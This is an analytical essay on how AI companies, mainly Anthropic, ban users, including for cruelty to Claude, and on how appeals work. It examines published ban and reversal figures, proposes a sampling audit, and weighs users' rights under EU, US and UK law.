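None of these procedures was written with the purpose test in mind. Inflection AI's chatbot, Pi, is a closer precedent. *My account is suspended* explains that the company can suspend users for breaking its policies on "respectful use". Users who think this was a mistake can write to the company through a support form. Inflection AI tells users to be "respectful and kind in conversations", which is broader than Anthropic's rule against needless cruelty. It doesn't explain how a reviewer would treat a user who was rude for a reason.

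### Anthropic's figures since 2024

Anthropic (2025) began publishing figures on bans, appeals and reversals in February 2025. The table combines the first report with the updates of August 2025, January 2026 and 23 July 2026. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
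| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37 |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold compared with the previous half-year, but reversals rose about 25-fold. If the overturn rate had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully, or restored thousands of accounts after finding a single faulty filter.

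The figures may also cover different kinds of bans in different reports. In the first two reports, Anthropic described the bans as enforcing its usage policy. Since January 2026, it has said they also enforce its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If it began counting bans under those additional rules, that would explain part of the increase, but it may only have described the same count more fully.

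The July figures spread widely in October, after a wave of complaints about bans. 新智元 calculated that nine in ten appeals fail and concluded that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one. The failure rate doesn't show this, because nearly all appeals should fail if nearly all the bans were correct. 新智元 also assumed that most people who appealed were developers and other heavy users, but Anthropic's figures give no evidence of that.

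A low overturn rate could mean that the bans were correct or that reviewers approve whatever the system decided. A high rate could result from careless bans or from reviewers who are willing to admit mistakes.

### Why the figures don't give an error rate

The appeal figures don't establish how many bans in early 2026 were wrongful. Dividing reversals by bans gives 0.37%, or 42,000 mistakes, but this assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and that Anthropic reinstated nobody else. Applying the overturn rate of 10.6% to every ban gives 1.2 million, which assumes that reviewers never erred and that users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did.

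People who appeal are a self-selected group. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, says that deliberate rule-breakers are unlikely to waste time on an appeal, while people who appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong. If this is true of Claude's users, the figure of 1.2 million is probably too high. But some innocent users also give up, because they can't reach the form, don't know what to answer or move to a competitor.

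Two invented scenarios show how little the published totals settle. Both have 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 40,000 (80%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Of these, users who get their account back | 36,000 (90%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Appeals from correctly banned users | 358,000 | 298,000 |
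| Of these, users who get their account back | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of all bans that are wrongful | 0.4% | 8.8% |

Even 42,000 isn't a safe minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because a company may reverse a correct ban. In 2022 the group chat service Discord reinstated users it had banned by mistake, but also users who had broken a rule in a less harmful way, recognised this and seemed likely to follow the rules in future. Anthropic doesn't publish its grounds for reversing a ban.

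Anthropic also doesn't break its figures down by the reason for the ban, so a high error rate in a small category could go unnoticed. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country is easier to check than one for cruelty, and the two may have quite different error rates.

Timing also makes the reversal rate uncertain, because Anthropic counts the appeals users filed in a half-year, and some may still have been undecided when it ended. If 98,000 of the 398,000 appeals were pending and all the reversals came from the other 300,000, reviewers would have reversed 14% of the appeals they decided. Some reversals may also be of appeals filed in the previous half-year, which would make the true rate lower.

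Companies correct some mistakes without an appeal. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records an incident on 5 June in which OpenAI restored users it had incorrectly suspended, less than three hours after it began investigating. In the forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, Google announced that it was automatically lifting all bans in a group linked to third-party tools. A count of successful appeals might not include either kind of correction.

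### How an audit could find the error rate

Anthropic could estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. The audit might work like this:

1. Anthropic lists every ban from the half-year with the reason recorded at the time.
2. It draws a separate random sample for each reason.
3. It mixes in accounts that it didn't ban, and hides the original decision and any classifier scores.
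4. Two reviewers who had no part in the original decisions judge separately whether each account broke the rule.
5. Where the purpose is in doubt, somebody else asks the user about it and passes on the answer without revealing whether the account was banned.
6. Anthropic weights the error rate for each reason by the number of bans it accounts for, and adds up the results.

Sampling bans by reason matters because cruelty bans are likely to be rare. If they made up 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans, a random sample of 10,000 bans would probably include no more than one of them. If a separate sample of 400 cruelty bans found that 20 were wrong, the error rate for all cruelty bans would probably be between 3% and 8%.

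Weighting gives a fair total, but the separate results for each type of ban are more informative. Suppose that 0.2% of 11 million bans for fraud or location are wrong, along with 30% of 1,000 bans for cruelty and 5% of 399,000 bans for other reasons. The overall error rate would be only about 0.4%, which would obscure the much higher rate for cruelty bans.

The audit wouldn't be expensive. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every case, with 400 cases for each of the three reasons, it would take 800 hours. At $30 an hour that is $24,000, though reviewing the unbanned accounts and questioning users would add to the cost. An outside organisation could draw the sample, so that nobody had to trust the company's choice of cases.

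The audit would work best for bans that depend on checkable facts. In cruelty cases, some users wouldn't answer the question about their purpose and others would lie, so reviewers should be allowed to call a case undecidable. If they found 100 of 400 cruelty bans clearly wrong, 180 clearly right and 120 undecidable, Anthropic could report an error rate between 25% and 55%. Reporting that wide range would be much more honest than counting every undecidable case as a correct ban.

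### Overturn rates on social media

Social media companies often reverse a larger share of the decisions that users appeal. In the EU, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed over about two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the rate for very large platforms in the second half of 2025 at 39.1% of complaints with a reported outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at SHEIN, an online shop.

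These figures don't show whether Anthropic bans more accurately than TikTok moderates. Most of the other platforms' decisions probably concern individual posts or products, which a platform may remove quickly because it can easily restore them. SHEIN's rate may mean only that sellers successfully contest many routine removals. Account suspensions are a closer match, but there is less evidence on them. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), outside reviewers disagreed with 35% of suspensions and 52% of content removals, but they had been able to examine fewer than 150 suspensions.

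Discord is a somewhat better comparison, because much of what its users write is in private or semi-private conversations. Discord (2026) reports that 585,307 accounts appealed between March 2025 and March 2026, and that it removed sanctions from 10.37% of them. This rate is almost the same as Anthropic's latest, but Discord's figure includes appeals against warnings and temporary restrictions as well as bans.

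The success rate depends on whether we count appeals or accounts. Discord's figures by rule add up to about 1.07 million appeals, of which it granted about 83,000, or 7.7%. The rate is 10.4% if we count accounts instead, presumably because many accounts appealed more than once. Anthropic doesn't specify whether any users filed more than one of its 398,000 appeals.

The breakdown by rule is the most useful part of Discord's report:

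| Rule | Appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 13,920 | 21.53% |
| Hateful conduct | 74,968 | 17.07% |
| Violent and graphic content | 81,642 | 7.68% |
| Harassment and bullying | 199,482 | 6.16% |
| Violent extremism | 28,410 | 0.11% |

The rates for self-harm and hateful conduct fit the idea that reversals are more common where the meaning of a message depends on context. The rate for harassment doesn't, although telling harassment from banter also takes context. The differences could also come from how willing Discord is to give users another chance under each rule. Discord warns in its report against reading reversals as failures of enforcement.

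Another reason for caution is that an overturn rate can rise a great deal without the original decisions getting any worse. In one quarter of 2022, Discord granted only 733 of 122,714 appeals, or 0.6%. Its later figure also covers milder sanctions, and at the end of 2025 the company began letting users appeal inside its app and assigned more staff to appeals.

OpenAI is hard to add to the comparison. It has no single public table of bans and appeals like Anthropic's, according to *Public Data. Public Sources* from the campaign site No AI Lockout. OpenAI does report complaints in its EU data files, but it classes warnings as suspensions there, so the files would overstate how many users lost access.

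### The Santa Clara Principles

The best-known standard for appeals comes from a group of human rights organisations, campaigners and academics who met in Santa Clara, California, in 2018. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed their recommendations. Fourteen organisations wrote the current, longer version of the Santa Clara Principles in 2020 and 2021. It asks companies to give users who appeal:

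- a clear procedure with a timeline, and a way to track progress;
- review by people who had no part in the first decision and who know the relevant language and culture;
- a chance to submit more information;
- the result, with enough reasoning to understand it.

The Santa Clara Principles also ask companies to publish figures on suspensions and appeals for each rule, and to say how many accounts they restored without an appeal. Anthropic's three totals are a start, but they include neither. Figures for each rule would at least show outsiders how many people Anthropic had banned for cruelty and how many of them had appealed.

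The text is mainly about platforms where users publish things, and it was not meant as a model for legislation. Its reasons for independent review apply equally to private chats. If anything, review matters more there, because no other users saw the exchange, so none can object to an unfair ban.

### Manual review and the risk of fraudulent appeals

Banned users have asked for similar protections. *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, by gck1, describes a petition asking Anthropic to review bans manually, offer fair appeals and restore legitimate accounts. No AI Lockout wants every private appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back".

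Fraudsters could swamp the reviewers, because a person with thousands of banned accounts can have a language model write a different, plausible appeal for each one. The network of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 could have produced 6% of the half-year's appeals.

Reviewing the present number of appeals looks affordable. At 20 minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 133,000 hours, or 140 people working full time for half a year, and cost $4 million at $30 an hour. If all 11.4 million bans led to appeals, reviewing them would take 4,000 people and cost $114 million. The objection therefore depends on how many more people would appeal if they expected a proper review.

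Maynard counts 1.65 million cases in six months in which very large platforms suspended users for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints. More than nine-tenths were at YouTube, which itself decided which complaints were unfounded. YouTube also reversed fewer decisions than most platforms, so the figure may include some persistent users who were right.

Companies can discourage mass appeals by making each one take more effort, for example by asking users to read the rule or write a few sentences. TSPA points out that this also puts off honest users, who may find it hard to argue their case and doubt that anyone will listen. OpenAI warns that it may act against users who make clearly unfounded complaints, a threat that is hard on people who don't know what they are accused of.

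It would be better to treat bans differently depending on the reason for them. Software could sort the appeals and group those from linked accounts, so that one investigator could handle a thousand together. According to TSPA, automation in appeals is often limited to tasks like this because appeals are meant to catch other systems' mistakes. But a person should read every appeal against a ban for cruelty. A fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to insult Claude, so there should be few of these appeals, and the risk of being swamped is a weak reason for refusing to read them.

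### What an appeal about purpose needs

Suppose a playwright wants to see how Claude responds to hostility, so she spends three evenings telling it that it is worthless, and Anthropic bans her. The appeal form should show her those conversations, even if Anthropic restricts the rest of her data.

The reviewer also needs to see the messages that led to the ban. Appeals Centre Europe asked platforms for the last post that had led to each suspension, but in the vast majority of cases didn't receive it. Platforms sometimes sent the user's short profile description instead, which was of little use. A reviewer who saw only the playwright's account history and the label "cruelty" would also lack the content needed to judge the ban.

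She also needs room to explain. An appeal can be as simple as clicking a button, but that gives the reviewer no new information. TSPA notes that an open text field gives reviewers useful context, although users can lie in it or abuse the staff who read it. When a ban depends on the user's purpose, the context is worth that risk. The form could ask what she was trying to do, when she had the idea and whether anything from before the ban supports her explanation, such as a dated draft or an e-mail to a director.

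The person who reads her answer shouldn't be the one who banned her, because someone who has already decided that she was cruel may see the story about the play as an excuse. Suppose her explanation would convince four in five new reviewers but only one in five of the original reviewers. Of 100 users in her position, 60 more would then get their accounts back if a new reviewer read their answers.

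The new reviewer should also ask whether the evidence, including the playwright's explanation, is now strong enough to justify a ban. A reviewer who asks only whether the original ban was reasonable will probably reject her appeal, because her messages did look like abuse. A reviewer who still thinks it 60% likely that she was being cruel for its own sake should give the account back, since a ban needs far more certainty than that. Anthropic would then record a reversal without having established that she was innocent.

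Anthropic could also reinstate users who admit they were cruel and agree to stop, as Discord once did for less serious violations. That would be sensible for a first offence, since the harm to Claude is so uncertain. But it shouldn't be the easiest way to win an appeal, or the playwright might falsely confess because she expects nobody to believe she was writing a play.

If she loses the appeal, the reviewer should tell her which part of her explanation they doubted. For example, if she mentioned a draft without attaching it, she could send it with a second appeal.

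## What the law requires of a ban and an appeal

Anthropic could voluntarily adopt every safeguard discussed so far, but a banned user can insist only on those the law requires. In the European Union, users of social networks have a right to be given reasons for a ban and to use a complaint procedure that involves people. It is uncertain how many of these rights extend to someone who chats privately with a model. In the United States, a banned user's rights depend mostly on the contract Anthropic wrote.

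### Four duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store information for other people. An intermediary that stores information at a user's request is a hosting service. If it also spreads that information to the public at the user's request, it is an online platform and has more duties. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of part of the act, contains the four articles that matter most to a banned user:

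| Article | What the company must do | Services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | State its restrictions clearly and enforce them with regard to users' fundamental rights | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Give a banned user a statement of reasons | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 20 | Let users complain, free of charge, for at least six months | Online platforms |
| 21 | Engage with an outside dispute body of the user's choice | Online platforms |

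Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

Article 14 requires a company to describe its restrictions, and any algorithms and human reviewers it uses to enforce them, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". A clause that doesn't define "needless" is open to challenge as unclear. The duty to enforce restrictions proportionately may help users more. For example, if Anthropic banned a novelist over her first torture scene, it would have to explain why closing the chat was not enough.

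Article 17 would require the company to give its reasons for a ban no later than the day the ban takes effect. The company would have to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the user's content broke that rule, whether it used automation and how the user can contest the decision. The statement must be specific enough for the user to contest the ban effectively, so "you broke the usage policy" would not be enough.

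The duty to give reasons doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and the act's explanatory notes mention bots and fake accounts as examples of such deception. This exemption addresses part of the companies' argument for giving little explanation.

Article 17 also covers only bans that a company imposes because of information the user provided. It doesn't clearly help someone Anthropic banned for living in an unsupported country. Cruelty in a private chat consists of messages, which are information the user provided, though Anthropic might argue that it bans users under the cruelty clause for their conduct instead.

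Article 20 suits disputes about purpose well. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains information showing that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the sanction, and a playwright's explanation of her experiment could provide that information. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform can't rely on software alone to make it.

A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The decision doesn't bind either side, and the user can still go to court.

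### Whether a private chat is covered

The EU has classified one chatbot so far, and only in part. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot in any of the act's top categories (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can, among other things, search the web. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the category previously contained only Google Search and Bing, so Claude was not in it.

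The designation does little for banned users. A search engine is an intermediary service, so Article 14 applies to it. From January 2027 OpenAI must also publish a short summary of its terms, including the remedies available to users, but this duty doesn't create new remedies. Articles 20 and 21 refer only to online platforms.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many people use the chat function without searching the web. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. They write that it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function.

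A banned user's right to reasons therefore depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one:

1. The user, not the company, provides the prompt.
2. ChatGPT stores it, because a conversation needs a record of what came before.
3. Users implicitly ask for this storage. They return to old chats, continue them and share them.
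4. ChatGPT therefore stores information that the user provided, at the user's request, which is the definition of hosting.

The third step is the weakest, since few people use a chatbot to store their questions. Lorente and Gardhouse also report an objection by Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot is not like a host because the model, not the user, produces the text. That objection is good when the dispute is about the model's answers, but much weaker for a ban under the cruelty clause, which is about what the user typed. The legal scholar Joan Barata doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the act's three categories of intermediary, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. The EU court rulings on hosting that Lorente and Gardhouse cite concern services other than chatbots, so a company can seriously contest a user's argument based on Article 17.

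The argument that Articles 20 and 21 apply is weaker, because they cover only online platforms, which must make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private prompts don't meet this test, and they think even chats shared through a link don't. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish for others, usually do. It is a little strange that someone who publishes a chatbot designed to be tormented may therefore get a formal complaint procedure and an outside dispute body when the playwright who spent three evenings in a private chat does not.

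Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act but doesn't list them in its February 2026 overview. The overview describes how the company and its outside search provider block web addresses, which suggests that web search is covered. It also mentions action against accounts.

In the terms for European consumers that took effect in October 2025, Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to tell whoever posted or owns third-party content why the company took it down, with exceptions for investigations and legal risk. The terms include no such promise to users who lose their accounts.

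### Automated bans and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be more useful to a banned user, because it applies to personal data whether or not a chatbot is a hosting service. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

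Article 22 applies only if a ban is fully automated. Anthropic's overview attributes enforcement to classifiers and doesn't mention a human decision, which supports a user's argument that a ban was automated but doesn't prove it. Article 22 might still apply if a reviewer simply confirms whatever the classifier flagged. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but a reviewer who always follows a score raises the same problem.

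The ban must also affect the user seriously enough. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, so terminating a paid account probably qualifies. Closing one chat almost certainly doesn't qualify.

The nearest precedent for account bans is a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions with significant effects, and considered the staff's involvement hardly more than symbolic. The drivers had lost their income, though. A programmer whose business depends on Claude could make a similar claim, but someone who chats for fun would have to rely on the loss of the contract.

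The EU's 2024 directive on platform work has since gone further for such workers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform to give the worker written reasons. The directive protects people who find work through a platform, so it doesn't cover a novelist who uses Claude as a tool.

### The right to an explanation

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman a phone contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit company how it had assessed her. The information she received indicated that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand, and the company claimed that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more.

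The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. That right is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, so the explanation has to be short and intelligible. A company can't satisfy it by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

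If a classifier banned a user for cruelty, a proper explanation might state which chats the system analysed, what it treated as signs of cruelty and how those signs led to the ban. The company could withhold its exact thresholds, at least at first. If the ban was automated, a notice that mentions only "a large number of signals", like the one a Claude user reported in October, would hardly be enough.

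The ruling is less useful to a user if a person really made the decision, because the right to this kind of explanation applies to automated decisions. A company could therefore reduce what it has to explain by adding a conscientious reviewer. Most users would still be better off, but a reviewer can misread a playwright's purpose as badly as a classifier can, and the playwright would then have no right to an explanation under Article 22. She could still demand a copy of her personal data, which should include her chats.

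The sum at stake in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was small, which is encouraging for people with cheap subscriptions. But the judges were asked what an explanation must contain, and did not decide how serious a decision must be before Article 22 applies.

These rights may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments to laws including the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the changes were not yet law. The campaign group Liberties warns that the proposed text would make it harder for people to obtain their data. The Commission's original proposal would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than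 protecting their data. A company might give this as its reason for refusing a user who wanted the data to fight a ban. It would be a weak reason if the ban was automated, since the court regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

### Contract and consumer law in the United States

American law largely leaves companies free to choose their customers. The constitutional rights to free speech and due process restrain the government, not a private company that closes an account. Discrimination laws forbid companies from refusing customers for some reasons, such as race, but not from refusing someone for being rude to a chatbot.

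Most of the rest depends on the contract. Anthropic's American consumer terms, also from October 2025, let the company end a user's access without notice or a refund if it believes the user has broken the terms. It can also end a subscription for any other reason, but then it refunds the unused part. A user who proved in court that they had never been cruel to Claude might therefore get back part of a month's fee but not the account.

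The European terms are slightly stricter on Anthropic. The company must believe that a breach was "material" before it ends a subscription without notice, and it must give 30 days' notice for other terminations. A user's lawyer would surely point out that both sets of terms refer to what Anthropic believes, while the usage policy, which is part of both contracts, now refers to what the company suspects.

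The American terms also make a lawsuit unattractive. Users have to sue in San Francisco under California law, and the terms limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is more. The limit is $120 for somebody who pays $20 a month.

Consumer-protection law could also help a banned user, because companies may not deceive their customers. Anthropic announced that dark creative themes are exempt from the cruelty clause, and it promises on a help page to warn users before suspending them. If it banned a novelist without warning for writing a torture scene, she could argue that it had misled her. She would need to show more than an unfair decision, typically that she relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue deceptive practices, but individuals can't sue under the federal act it enforces,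 so they have to use state law.

State laws on social media come closest to the European rules. A Texas law of 2021 requires the largest social networks to explain why they removed a user's content and to offer an appeal. The law covers only services on which users communicate with other users, so it doesn't apply to a private chat with Claude. Technology companies have challenged the law as a violation of their freedom of speech, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court without settling it. A state that extended such duties to AI companies could expect the same challenge.

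### The United Kingdom

British law lies between the two. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22, so companies can automate more decisions. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. Terms that may be unfair include those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. A user could argue that a mere suspicion of cruelty to software is not a serious ground. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services and services where users encounter each other's content, so it offers little help to someone banned over a private chat.

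### One novelist in Germany and in Texas

Suppose an office worker writes a novel in the evenings and pays for Claude. On 1 December 2026 Anthropic bans her under the cruelty clause because of her torture scenes, but cites only its usage policy in the notice. In either country she should immediately ask for an export of her data, because the terms allow Anthropic to delete her chats after a termination.

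If she lives in Germany, her contract is with Anthropic Ireland, and she has several options:

- She can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, whether the ban was automated and, if so, how the system reached it. Anthropic has one month to answer, so a request on the day of the ban would be due at the start of January. The company can extend this by two months if the request is complex.
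- If the ban was automated, she can demand that a person reconsider it and take her account of the novel into consideration. The GDPR sets the same one-month limit for telling her what the company has done about this.
- She can demand a statement of reasons under Article 17. If her chats count as hosted information, Anthropic already owed her one on 1 December.
- She can complain to the authorities for free. Data protection complaints go to her local authority, which would probably involve its Irish counterpart. Complaints under the Digital Services Act go to Germany's coordinator, which would pass them to Ireland.
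- She can sue in a German court, since the terms allow European consumers to use their local courts.

The complaint under the Digital Services Act is probably the least promising. Germany's coordinator acted on only 1.3% of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land. A court might be more useful. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook's terms had to promise users advance notice of a planned account suspension, the reason for it and a chance to respond, followed by a new decision. A fair decision about purpose needs almost exactly these steps. However, the judges weighed Facebook's interests against its users' freedom of expression on a social network. A court might find that a private chat deserves less protection, or that a novelist's artistic freedom deserves just as much.

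If she lives in Texas, her contract is with Anthropic in San Francisco. She can use the same voluntary appeal form, but Anthropic doesn't have to give her reasons or answer by a particular date. The Texas privacy act entitles her to a copy of her data, normally within 45 days, which here means by 15 January 2027. The copy would include the torture scenes but not Anthropic's opinion of them. If the company ignored her request, she could complain to the state's attorney general but couldn't sue under that act herself.

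She could also threaten to sue for deception, arguing that she relied on the exemption for dark creative themes. The two sides would probably argue about whether the case belonged in San Francisco and whether Texas consumer law applied before they discussed the torture scenes. Few lawyers would take the case, because at most $120 would be at stake under the contract.

A professional novelist could be worse off in both countries. The European terms apply to people who use Claude wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, and they forbid commercial use. A German who makes her living from novels might not count as a consumer under the contract, and might breach it just by using Claude for her work, even if she writes nothing cruel. The American terms have no general ban on commercial use, but the Texas privacy act protects people only in their private or household lives.

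### Whether AI users should have the same rights as platform users

The case for extending platform rights to AI services starts with users' dependence on them. Only a few companies offer the strongest models, and people increasingly keep their work, notes and business processes with one of them. When Anthropic locked out the Argentine firm Belo, more than 60 employees lost a tool they used every day. A company that can do this to its customers should at least have to tell them why. The present rules also protect the wrong people to some extent, because the right to complain depends on whether a user published something, not on how much they lost.

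But lawmakers treated publication as important because a social network controls who can speak to an audience. A ban from Claude doesn't silence anyone, and changing chatbots is easier than leaving a network where all one's friends are. These differences weaken the comparison, though less so for a business that has built Claude into its product or for someone whose drafts are locked in the old account.

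The largest companies seem able to afford human review of every appeal. On the earlier estimate, it would cost Anthropic only a tiny fraction of its revenue. Smaller companies could find it much harder to afford, but the Digital Services Act already provides a model for exempting them.

Barata raises a more awkward difficulty with formally requiring AI companies to give reasons. Tech Policy Press quotes him as saying that an AI company builds some of its content policies into the technology instead of writing them all as rules. Nobody may be able to say precisely why Claude refused a request or ended a chat. It would be sensible to require reasons only for suspensions and terminations, which a company decides on separately and can explain.

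Such rights could also help abusers. A network that copies Claude through thousands of accounts would benefit from a statement of reasons for each ban. The existing exemption might not cover such a network, because its prompts aren't really "commercial content" in the way that spam is. A law for AI services would need a wider exemption for coordinated fraud, with some check on companies that applied it to ordinary users, including those accused of cruelty.

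Access to an outside dispute body is the hardest right to extend, because the body's staff would have to read private chats, which may contain secrets about people who never agreed to have them read. But Anthropic wrote the cruelty clause, trained the model the clause protects and judges the users accused of breaking it, so an outsider's opinion would be more useful here than in most disputes. The user could decide whether it was worth the loss of privacy. A playwright who didn't want a stranger to read her three evenings of abusive chats could stop at the company's own review.
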